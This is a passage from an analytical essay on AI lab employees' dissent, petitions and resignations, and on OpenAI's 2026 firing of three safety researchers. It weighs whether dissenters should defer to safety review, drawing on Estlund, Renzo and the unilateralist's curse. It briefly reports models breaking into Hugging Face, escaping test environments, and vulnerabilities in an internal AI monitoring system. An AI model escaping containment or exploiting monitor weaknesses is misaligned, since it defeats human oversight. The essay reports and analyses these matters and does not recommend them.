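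The signatories also explained why they had not just asked their own employers to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Even after a perfectly fair hearing, no single lab could have granted their request, because no lab can control its rivals.

An open letter can also tell people what their colleagues and competitors think, which a confidential report can't. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. Staff at Google and OpenAI made the same point in an earlier letter that urged limits on military AI, after Anthropic refused the government's terms. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google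 and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Their objection concerned their employers' decision on whether to accept terms that a competitor had rejected.

Of the 1,134 people on the saved list, 267, nearly a quarter, signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously, even though the head of Anthropic had signed it. Some may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid attention online or trouble with a future employer. Most staff did not sign. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, used LinkedIn figures to estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Those who had not signed might have disagreed with the letter, been too busy, or not yet seen it.

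### One left and two stayed

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted their rivals even less.

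Coxon did not single out one release or one unfair meeting. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework would not have helped someone who thought the company was reckless even when it followed the framework.

Two senior colleagues then publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men stayed at Anthropic, and all three had signed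 the July petition.

Their disagreement was evidently not about whether AI is dangerous. People who share Hubinger's estimate can still disagree about whether working at Anthropic makes things better. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if Anthropic stays in the race and 20 per cent if it drops out and more careless companies continue without it. That person can find a 15 per cent risk appalling and still choose to work there. Someone who thinks Anthropic's presence speeds up the race, and so raises the risk from 15 per cent to 20, should leave. Testing a model can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on how rival companies and governments would behave.

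Hubinger and Marks also showed that senior safety staff at Anthropic can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, at least for a time. But Amodei had signed the same petition, so they were not sharply contradicting the company's official position. A junior engineer who attacked a particular release might be treated differently.

### Sorting the objections

| Case | Main target | Reason for placing it there |
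|---|---|---|
| Leike resigns, 2024 | Decision | More computing power for safety might have kept him |
| Kokotajlo resigns, 2024 | Whole enterprise, as OpenAI ran it | He no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI |
| Exit agreements and *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Procedure | Staff wanted freedom to speak and did not ask for a different release decision |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Procedure | Staff complained about the time for testing, not about a known danger |
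| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Decision | Testers gave their views and OpenAI released the update anyway |
| Letter on military AI, 2026 | Decision | Staff wanted limits on what their employers would agree to |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Whole enterprise, mainly its speed | No single company could grant the request |
| Coxon resigns, 2026 | Whole enterprise | He thought that both labs were racing recklessly |
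| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 2026 | No known objection | OpenAI accepted its testers' results |
| Robinson resigns, 2026 | Procedure | He still objected after OpenAI had withheld a model |

Some of these placements are debatable. Leike complained about safety processes as well as priorities, and Robinson's essay covers the whole industry. Where people went next gives a little more evidence. Leike joined Anthropic, which also builds powerful models, so he can hardly have thought that nobody should build them. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI and signed *A Right to Warn*, now work at Anthropic too. Coxon also left OpenAI for Anthropic but then resigned from there, which fits an objection to the enterprise better.

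In the GPT-4o case, staff wanted more time to test, and Robinson wanted safeguards that would still work when somebody made a mistake. In Leventhal's terms, these were concerns about accuracy. The signatories of *A Right to Warn* did complain about voice, but they wanted an audience beyond their managers. These procedural complaints have little to do with courtesy or respect, whereas much of the psychology of procedural fairness concerns people who want an authority to listen and treat them well. Holding more meetings in response would probably annoy these critics.

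Some staff objected to the procedure in a way that no lab could resolve by improving its own review, because they did not think the decision belonged to the lab. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the petition that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace of progress. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because voluntary commitments were not enough. Jackson argued that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. For these critics, treating employees better still leaves out the people with the strongest claim to a say, namely everyone else who would bear the risk.

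The cases are consistent with the finding that a fair procedure does less to make a decision legitimate to people with strong moral convictions, but they are a poor test of it because no lab varied its procedure and nobody measured how strongly the dissenters felt beforehand. It is also unclear how most dissenters tried to resolve the matter internally. Public accounts include arguments with executives and doubts that testers reported, but no formal complaint that ended in a ruling.

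### The people who are not in the table

Suppose that 100 employees object to a release. The review persuades 40 of them that they were wrong, and 20 get the terms of the release changed. Another 35 remain unhappy but say nothing, and 5 resign or talk to a reporter. Anyone who studied only the last 5 would conclude that safety review never persuades anyone, although it resolved 60 of the 100 objections.

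The real record has the same gap, and nobody knows how large it is. The record also probably overrepresents dissenters who reject the whole enterprise. When a lab gives a tester another week or changes the terms of a release, the objection usually disappears without anyone outside hearing of it. A lab has no similar remedy for someone who thinks the race itself is indefensible, and that person has more reason to address the public because only governments or several companies together could do what they want.

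OpenAI's exit agreements distorted the earlier part of the record. More than 500 people may have signed them, according to an estimate cited by AIWI, and any who left over safety had promised not to say so. Public criticism of the company became more common after 2024, but part of the increase may have come from people who had held the same views for years and could now express them. Praise from people who left before then is also hard to interpret. When Sutskever left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may well have meant it, but few people leaving at that time were free to say the opposite.

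Staff have duties of confidentiality even without those agreements. Kokotajlo remained bound by the duty he accepted when he joined. A former employee can therefore say they lost confidence in the leadership, but often can't describe the meeting where it happened or the test result they were arguing about. This makes public objections sound vaguer and more sweeping than they may have been inside the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 may have made their former colleagues even more cautious.

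### Pay, shares and rival employers

Some of these people may have had unstated reasons for leaving. AI researchers are in great demand, and someone who moves to a competitor has an interest in describing their old employer as careless. Any manager who had lost a dispute over resources could also have made Leike's complaint about computing power.

Salib argues that such explanations fail for Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to study the dangers of advanced AI, and both of them could have moved to well-paid work there on making models more capable. Salib reasons that they would give that up only if the company had really abandoned safety or they were deluded about the risk. But Anthropic offered Leike similar work within weeks, so leaving OpenAI did not mean giving up the problem. OpenAI may also still have cared about safety but had less confidence than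 Leike in his team's approach. Salib argues that even if the disagreement was reasonable, closing the team so soon would have been irresponsible. That may be true, but it is a criticism of OpenAI's decision and doesn't show why Leike left.

Kokotajlo's case is the best evidence against a financial motive. When he refused to sign the exit agreement, he expected to lose most of his family's wealth and could not have known that OpenAI would back down. Coxon left Anthropic while it was preparing to go public, which it reportedly hoped to do as early as mid-October. He would normally have kept any vested shares, so he may have given up less than it seems. But he criticised two of the most likely employers for someone with his skills.

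Money can explain why staff stay silent at least as well as it explains why they leave. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees with unvested shares in either company had a strong reason to stay until the shares vested, whatever they thought of the latest release. Others stay because they think they can do more good from inside, or because they like their colleagues. So if a lab keeps nearly all its safety staff after a disputed decision, that alone doesn't show whether its review persuaded them.

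## What do OpenAI's October 2026 firings show about trust in the process?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had helped the company judge whether models were safe to release, though the dispute was not about the safety of a particular model. Colleagues who could not see the evidence against the three had to guess whether anyone who objected could also be fired.

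OpenAI says the three people it fired mishandled sensitive information, but they say they were doing their jobs. The evidence that would settle this isn't public, but enough is known to judge parts of how OpenAI handled the case.

### What the researchers say

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, Wang had co-led its programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and Balesni had tested models for misalignment. Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, or how well people can spot problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

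Over the summer they often dealt with people outside the company. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

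*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Huo and Forlini, 2026) quotes the letter and social media posts in which the researchers gave their own accounts.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
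| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

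All three deny being The Information's source and say its article damaged their work on agreements between companies. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They call the rumour mistaken and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

These denials do not fully rule out OpenAI's version. The three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", which is weaker than saying they broke no written rule. Perhaps no rule covered their conduct, or everybody ignored the one that did.

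### What OpenAI says

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

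OpenAI told Huo that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter appeared, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises the main findings of a longer investigation that the Journal published on 22 October. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The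 company suspected leaks of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. None of the coverage links the three researchers to that case, but the arrest may have made the company less forgiving.

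OpenAI's claim that it did not fire the three for their opinions has some support, because the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appears to hold similar ones. According to the letter, he was among the 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition. He has also said publicly that monitorability is fragile and getting worse, which is close to what the three believe.

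But the researchers' complaint is mostly about how they acted on those opinions. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. A company can tolerate that view in a petition and still punish someone who acts on it, and the punishment may or may not be deserved.

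### Was the procedure fair?

The table applies the main rules of fair procedure to the case. "Agreed" means both sides' public statements are consistent on the point, "disputed" means they conflict, and "unknown" means at most one side has addressed it.

| Rule | Point | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | OpenAI had policies on sensitive information | Agreed |
| Prior notice | The policies clearly ruled out what the three did | Disputed |
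| Consistency | OpenAI had accepted similar conduct before | Unknown (the researchers say so) |
| A chance to answer | The three could respond to each allegation | Unknown (the researchers suggest not) |
| Reasons | OpenAI gave a general reason | Agreed |
| Reasons | OpenAI gave the three specific details in private | Unknown (Korbak says it gave him none) |
| Neutral decider | The people who decided had no stake in the dispute | Unknown |
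| Neutral decider | The decision had nothing to do with safety advocacy | Disputed |
| Appeal | The three could ask someone else to review the decision | Unknown |

Both sides could be partly right about whether staff had prior notice of the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear ban on sharing secrets without telling staff how it applied to METR's investigators, who were already reading internal records with the company's permission. OpenAI has said it agrees with the letter's recommendations, one of which is to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This suggests that the rules on such work were not already clear.

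Wang's case is simpler. Employees know not to read an executive's private email even without a policy, so the question is whether she did it on purpose. The company's records should show when she asked IT to remove her access, when she opened the message and when she reported it. If they support her account, this incident alone would not seem to justify dismissal. But OpenAI alleges repeated violations, so it may have had other evidence against her.

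The dismissals have a precedent in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers with ties to its safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the main official reason for his firing was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. Staff therefore had some warning that OpenAI might fire people for such sharing.

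But Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that a separate memo about security was the reason he was fired rather than warned. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that this would be retaliation against a whistleblower if true, and notes that Mowshowitz had seen no denial. The precedent therefore gives staff reason to expect strictness, but also to suspect that a leak is not always the real reason for a firing. A better test of consistency would be whether anyone else at OpenAI shared similar material in the summer of 2026 and kept their job, but only OpenAI can say whether that happened.

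OpenAI's investigators evidently had some contact with the researchers, because they asked to see the researchers' phones. But asking for someone's phone doesn't give them a chance to answer an accusation. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said to METR or when, and a person can't rebut an accusation without knowing which conversation it refers to. The rumour about the memo may have had nothing to do with the decision. If it contributed, and OpenAI never mentioned it to the researchers, they lost the chance to correct a possible mistake.

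OpenAI has ordinary reasons for saying little in public. Describing the leaked information might spread it further, and if OpenAI publishes accusations against former staff, it may have to defend them in court. These are weaker reasons for withholding details from the researchers, who already know what they wrote. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

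It is also unclear who made the decision. Korbak learned of it in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, but that person may only have delivered the news. If the executive whose email Wang opened helped decide her case, she did not have a neutral decision-maker.

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They did not ask for their jobs back or for a review of the dismissals. By 23 October, the press had reported no reply from any of these bodies and no lawsuit, although either could exist without being public.

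### Why colleagues may take it as evidence about safety review

Staff have good reason to connect how OpenAI fires someone for a leak with how it approves a model, even though the procedures are separate, because safety review depends on people volunteering bad news to the company that controls their careers. An employee who thinks OpenAI dismissed the three unfairly will wonder whether it weighs objections to a release any more fairly.

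Most employees can observe very little of either procedure. Van den Bos and Lind's theory predicts that they will judge the company's trustworthiness by what they can see, and they saw or heard that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. OpenAI's statement can't do much to correct that impression, because a company would say that the employee had broken clear policies whether it had excellent grounds for the dismissal or only a pretext.

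Staff don't need to believe the researchers to become more cautious. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the three committed a serious breach and a 20 per cent chance that they did only what everyone else was doing. A 20 per cent chance that OpenAI fires people for ordinary conversations with evaluators may be enough to make the engineer answer METR's next question in much less detail.

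After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Each closure may have had a sensible reason, but someone who has watched all of them is more likely to see the October 2026 dismissals as part of a pattern.

Other colleagues may have come to trust the company more. Those who had been careful with secrets might resent people who were not, and a lab that can't protect its model designs also has a safety problem. Some staff know how people really worked with METR over the summer, so they can judge better than any outsider whether the three did anything unusual.

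The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but there is little independent evidence for this. Forlini reports continuing controversy inside OpenAI, which shows that staff were talking about the case, at least to one another. The memo of 7 October is indirect evidence, since a research leader would probably not have told staff that OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising concerns unless some of them worried that it does. Neither the report nor the memo shows that anyone has withheld a concern. David Robinson publicly criticised OpenAI's culture that week, but he had already left the company.

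A chilling effect is hard to detect because a warning that nobody gives leaves no record. Two decades of staff surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not settle whether the agency had one, and OpenAI has published no comparable survey. It would help to know how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators before and after October, and how many concerns they raised in launch reviews. The research on fear and silence makes a chilling effect plausible, but nobody has yet measured it.

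### Evaluators need candour and labs need secrets

Even a perfectly fair employer would have trouble deciding what safety researchers may tell outsiders. EconoTimes reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. METR found vulnerabilities in the historical version it examined. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected the system in use, but METR had not checked this.

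OpenAI benefited from having outsiders look for these weaknesses. But a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would also be very useful to an attacker, so the company has good reason to control who sees it. METR can't confirm that the weaknesses are fixed unless someone at OpenAI gives it more information.

Written reports alone would be a poor substitute for conversation. An evaluator who receives a set of records often won't know which ones are missing, or that a reassuring chart leaves out the worst week. An engineer inside the company can quickly tell them. This frankness makes the contact valuable, but an engineer speaking frankly might also accidentally reveal a detail about the next model.

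The problem was even more acute in Balesni's work. Companies can't agree to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor without discussing those designs to some extent. But a new model design is among a lab's most valuable secrets, and the other parties to the agreement are its competitors. Balesni says he was coordinating with board members and senior executives, and that they supported the effort. If so, OpenAI approved of the project, but it may not have approved of everything he told people.

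Whistleblower law offers little help here because California's SB 53 does not cover disclosures to METR. A researcher who reports a danger to METR may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general, even though METR's staff are best able to understand it.

### What clear rules could settle

Rules written in advance could have prevented several parts of this dispute. OpenAI could have told staff which messaging apps they could use with evaluators and required them to keep the messages. Signal's encryption protects conversations from hackers, but disappearing messages destroy the evidence the company would need to prove a leak and the researcher would need to disprove one. A named person who could decide within hours whether a document was safe to share would also have helped, because staff investigating rogue AI agents can't wait a week for an answer.

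Wang's account suggests another rule, that people who promptly report an accidental breach should not lose their jobs over it. Without that assurance, the next employee who opens the wrong email has a good reason to say nothing.

Even clear rules would leave some decisions to judgement. Nobody had investigated an incident like the Hugging Face attack before, and no list drawn up in June would have covered every question METR asked in August. Managers could also enforce a clear rule selectively, punishing a critic for a breach they overlook in most staff. Detecting this would require comparing similar cases.

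A clear rule can also defeat its purpose. If OpenAI's lawyers had to approve every message to METR, staff would know exactly what was allowed, and the company could apply the rule consistently. But METR would learn mainly what the company was willing to share. A researcher who believed that OpenAI was hiding a serious danger might knowingly break the rule, and the dispute would then be about whether staff should obey it.

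The access Altman promised in September could ease the conflict, because evaluators working inside the company under contract would depend less on private chats with its staff. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was still finalising those contracts and had given no date for announcing the details.

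## Should a dissenter defer to a fair procedure when the stakes are catastrophic?

Psychologists can measure how often people accept decisions, but a dissenting researcher needs to know whether to accept a particular one. Suppose the lab's review was as fair as anyone could ask. Reviewers with no stake in the launch date heard the researcher's objection, answered it in writing and considered an appeal. They then approved a model that the researcher still thinks could kill thousands of people. Should the researcher now believe the model is safer than it seemed? If not, should they go along with the launch anyway? The answers can differ, because people can comply with a decision they don't believe is right.

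### A fair review can reach the wrong answer

The political philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether a right answer exists independently of them. In a lottery, nobody deserves the prize before the draw, and a fair draw makes the result fair. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that a criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and no set of rules will always lead a court to the truth.

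Safety review is mostly like a trial, in that a fair procedure can still reach the wrong result. A model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon does not depend on what the reviewers conclude, so they can approve a dangerous model even if everyone behaves perfectly. Nobody would accept a lottery to decide whether a model is safe, although a lab could use one to decide which of two equally deserving teams gets some spare computing time, and the losers would have no complaint.

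Disagreements about how much risk is acceptable are harder to classify. Someone might argue that, within some range, no answer is right until a fair procedure produces one. But the gamblers in Rawls's example of pure procedural justice had all chosen to bet, while most of the people a dangerous model might kill have not chosen to take that risk.

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that fairness alone can't explain why people should obey even a democratic government. Flipping a coin between two proposals would also be fair, he points out, because no one would have any influence over the outcome, and it would be much cheaper than an election. Since hardly anyone would accept government by coin flip, Estlund concludes that democratic decisions get their authority partly from a tendency to be correct.

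People should respect a jury's verdict, within limits, even when it is mistaken, but only because trials are much better than chance at telling the guilty from the innocent. For example, jailers should not free a convict whenever they disagree with the verdict, and neighbours should not punish someone the jury has acquitted.

In Estlund's view, a procedure must do better than chance, and better than the other procedures that all reasonable people could accept, to have authority. It does not have to be the most accurate one imaginable. A review in which the chief executive makes the final decision has a weak claim to authority by that standard, because a decider with no commercial interest in the launch could be just as accurate and would be easier for outsiders to accept.

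Estlund also warns against assuming that whoever knows best should be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being the best evaluator at a lab does not give a dissenter the right to decide on a release. The executives' right to direct the work comes mainly from the employees' agreement to work for them, and that agreement covers only the people who made it.

### How much should an approval reassure a dissenter?

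A dissenter can treat the review's conclusion as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the review makes mistakes. Suppose a researcher thinks a launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Among 1,000 such launches, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The table compares two invented reviews that approve 95 per cent of safe launches but differ in how many dangerous ones they approve.

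| | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches approved | Chance that an approved launch is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review that approves 30% of dangerous launches | 30 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 30 in 885, or about 3.4% |
| Review that approves 90% of dangerous launches | 90 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 90 in 945, or about 9.5% |

The more accurate review gives the researcher good reason to worry much less, while the other gives almost none, however courteous the reviewers are. Both could offer the same hearing, written reasons and appeal, so a researcher who knew only that the procedure was fair could not tell which review the lab was using. If the two seemed equally likely, the researcher should expect 60 per cent of dangerous launches to be approved, and an approval should lower their estimate of the risk to about 6.6 per cent.

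The researcher also has to consider whether the review could have found the particular danger that worries them. A review may catch most dangerous models and still have no test for that danger. Reviewers would then approve launches with it as often as launches without it, so their approval should not change the researcher's mind about it at all. Approval should therefore reassure the researcher much more if the reviewers saw their evidence and found a flaw in it than if the evidence never reached them.

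People who start out more worried should stay more worried after an approval. Someone who thought the launch had a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous would still put it at 24 per cent after the more accurate review approved it. Someone who was completely certain would not move at all, like the students in Skitka's murder trial experiment who already knew whether the defendant was guilty. But certainty is rarely justified in disputes about AI models, and a dissenter who claims it should ask what a good review could have found to change their mind.

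Even the lower figure, a 3.4 per cent chance that a launch is dangerous, may be unacceptable. If a dangerous launch would kill 10,000 people, that chance means about 340 expected deaths. If a lab makes 20 such launches with independent risks, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 50 per cent. Executives might reply that the model will also save lives, for instance by speeding up medical research, and the researcher would have to weigh that.

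### Complying without agreeing

A researcher who still thinks the launch is a mistake may have a duty to go along with it. Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, gives the example of Jason, a jailer whose prisoner has embezzled $1,000. A properly run court has sentenced the man to 20 years, although anything over five is morally indefensible. Jason could easily let him escape after five years. Estlund thinks Jason should keep him locked up, because deciding punishments is the court's job.

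More controversially, Estlund extends this to an executioner who knows that a condemned man is innocent, and to soldiers in an unjust war. He argues that a soldier should normally obey if the government has responsibly considered whether the war is just. Imprisoning someone for decades is already a grave harm, so anyone who thinks the jailer should obey but the executioner shouldn't has to explain why the greater severity of execution changes the duty.

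Estlund attaches conditions to this duty. The procedure that produced the order must be a responsible one, and some acts, such as torture, remain wrong whoever orders them. A jailer should first contest the decision by whatever means are available, and may resign after giving due notice. Estlund also leaves open an exception for a jailer who saw someone else commit the crime. An engineer who watched a model escape from its test environment is a bit like that witness, and has a much stronger claim to an exception than one who read the same reports as everyone else and found them more alarming.

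Estlund does not require the jailer to believe the verdict. He notes that someone who grew up with the defendant may have good evidence that the jury could not use. Likewise, an engineer may know from months of working with a model that its good behaviour in the final tests was unusual. The engineer can then have a duty to accept the reviewers' authority even with good reason to think the reviewers are wrong.

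The philosopher Massimo Renzo gives orders less weight in *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025). He argues that there is a presumption in favour of obeying a legitimate state that acts in good faith. If people have good grounds to believe that the state has made a mistake, and are confident enough about this, they may weigh its order against their other duties, and the duty not to kill innocent people will usually outweigh it. If they aren't confident enough, they should obey. They also have to scrutinise an order more carefully when the authority is prone to error and when a mistake would be grave. A lab's launch decisions often meet both conditions.

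A dissenter can reach Renzo's threshold while being very unsure whether a model is dangerous. Someone who thinks there is a 3.4 per cent risk that a model will kill thousands of people expects the launch to go well, but may be confident that approving it is a mistake, since no company should take such a risk. This confidence comes from a judgement about acceptable risk, on which the reviewers may have no special expertise, rather than from knowing more about the model than they do.

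Estlund and Renzo were writing about states, and a company has a weaker claim to obedience. Renzo thinks people should obey states mainly because life without a common authority would be dangerous, but an engineer who ignored a product decision wouldn't cause anarchy. An employee's duty rests more on an agreement to do the job, and Renzo observes that people can't create an obligation to commit a serious injustice by promising to commit one. The two sides disagree partly about whether a release that executives honestly think is safe enough counts as a serious injustice.

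Some philosophers think both accounts still demand too much obedience. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) argues that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately separates the seriously wrong orders that people must follow from those they needn't. This is a problem for a researcher, who would have to know which kind of order a launch involves. The risk of catastrophe also weakens any duty to obey that depends on mistakes being tolerable, and removes it if a mistake could destroy the society that the institution exists to serve.

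### Why one person should hesitate to act alone

The best case for deference holds even if the reviewers are no wiser than the dissenter. Suppose ten researchers know about a weakness in a model that attackers could exploit. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each researcher has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication is justified. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. With 20 researchers, it rises to about 88 per cent.

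*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement. Even if everyone is careful and cares only about the common good, the person who makes the largest error in favour of acting decides for the whole group. The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

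One remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. Another is for each person to ask what they should believe if they turn out to be the only one in favour. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the benefits seem to exceed the costs. If any of four people could act, each should do so only when the benefits seem to exceed the costs by at least roughly the typical error in their estimates.

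The simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to let someone else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work if everyone followed it, because the group would then make no more errors than one person does. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A safety review could do the same for a lab's staff even if the reviewers judged models no better than anyone else.

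This is a strong argument, but the 65 per cent figure depends on the ten people making independent mistakes. Colleagues who have read the same reports and talked to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would stay at 10 per cent. Staff also have strong reasons to keep quiet, including their salaries, their shares and the fear of dismissal. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that any of the ten did would be about 10 per cent.

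The same pressures can stop people from speaking when they should. If disclosure were justified but each of ten researchers had only a 5 per cent chance of disclosing, there would be a 60 per cent chance that nobody did. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle would make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They think scientists are no longer very reluctant, since science rewards originality. That may be true of publishing a discovery, but it seems much less true of reporting one's employer.

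Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so in an imaginary vote they would have rejected the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. A lab's executives would have an obvious motive to use it that way.

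The weight that the unilateralist's curse deserves also depends on who receives the information. Publishing a dangerous technique is irreversible, and one person's error is enough to cause the harm. Telling a regulator in confidence is much less drastic, because the regulator can investigate and do nothing if the researcher was mistaken.

### A lab can also act alone

Several companies may be able to release a model with the same dangerous ability. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that such a release is safe, the chance that at least one releases its model is 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example about climate engineering, in which 19 countries decide not to spray sulphates into the atmosphere and the twentieth does it anyway.

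Deferring to the lab's review therefore only moves the problem from individual researchers to labs. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about deferring to national laws where no international law applies, since the most optimistic country would then decide for everyone. At a lab, a researcher who defers may prevent a rash disclosure but help with a rash release. One lab's error could also spread to others. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival.

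Executives who use the unilateralist's curse as a reason for staff to stay quiet should therefore apply it to themselves too. If they would be the only ones to release a model of this kind, they should ask why the other labs have held back. Sometimes there will be a good answer, such as that their own lab has better safeguards. The other labs may also not have built such a model yet, in which case their not releasing one isn't evidence about whether it is safe.

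A dissenter can also avoid acting alone by asking a larger group to decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop some recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. A researcher who asks governments or several labs to settle a question jointly follows the principle of conformity better than one who leaves it to a single company.

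The curse can also make people too cautious. If ten reviewers each had a veto and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a safe model was dangerous, at least one of them would block it about 65 per cent of the time. This is a reason not to give every dissenter a veto, though a needless delay is usually much easier to correct than a disaster.

### The people who had no hearing

Even a review that treats every employee fairly may leave out nearly everyone who would suffer from its mistakes. Renzo explains why this matters by comparing a wrongly convicted prisoner with the victims of another country's pollution. The prisoner lives under the courts that made the mistake and arguably has a duty to support them that includes accepting their errors. But if a state orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that poisons people in a neighbouring state, the neighbours have no duty to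 accept this, because they were never under that state's authority.

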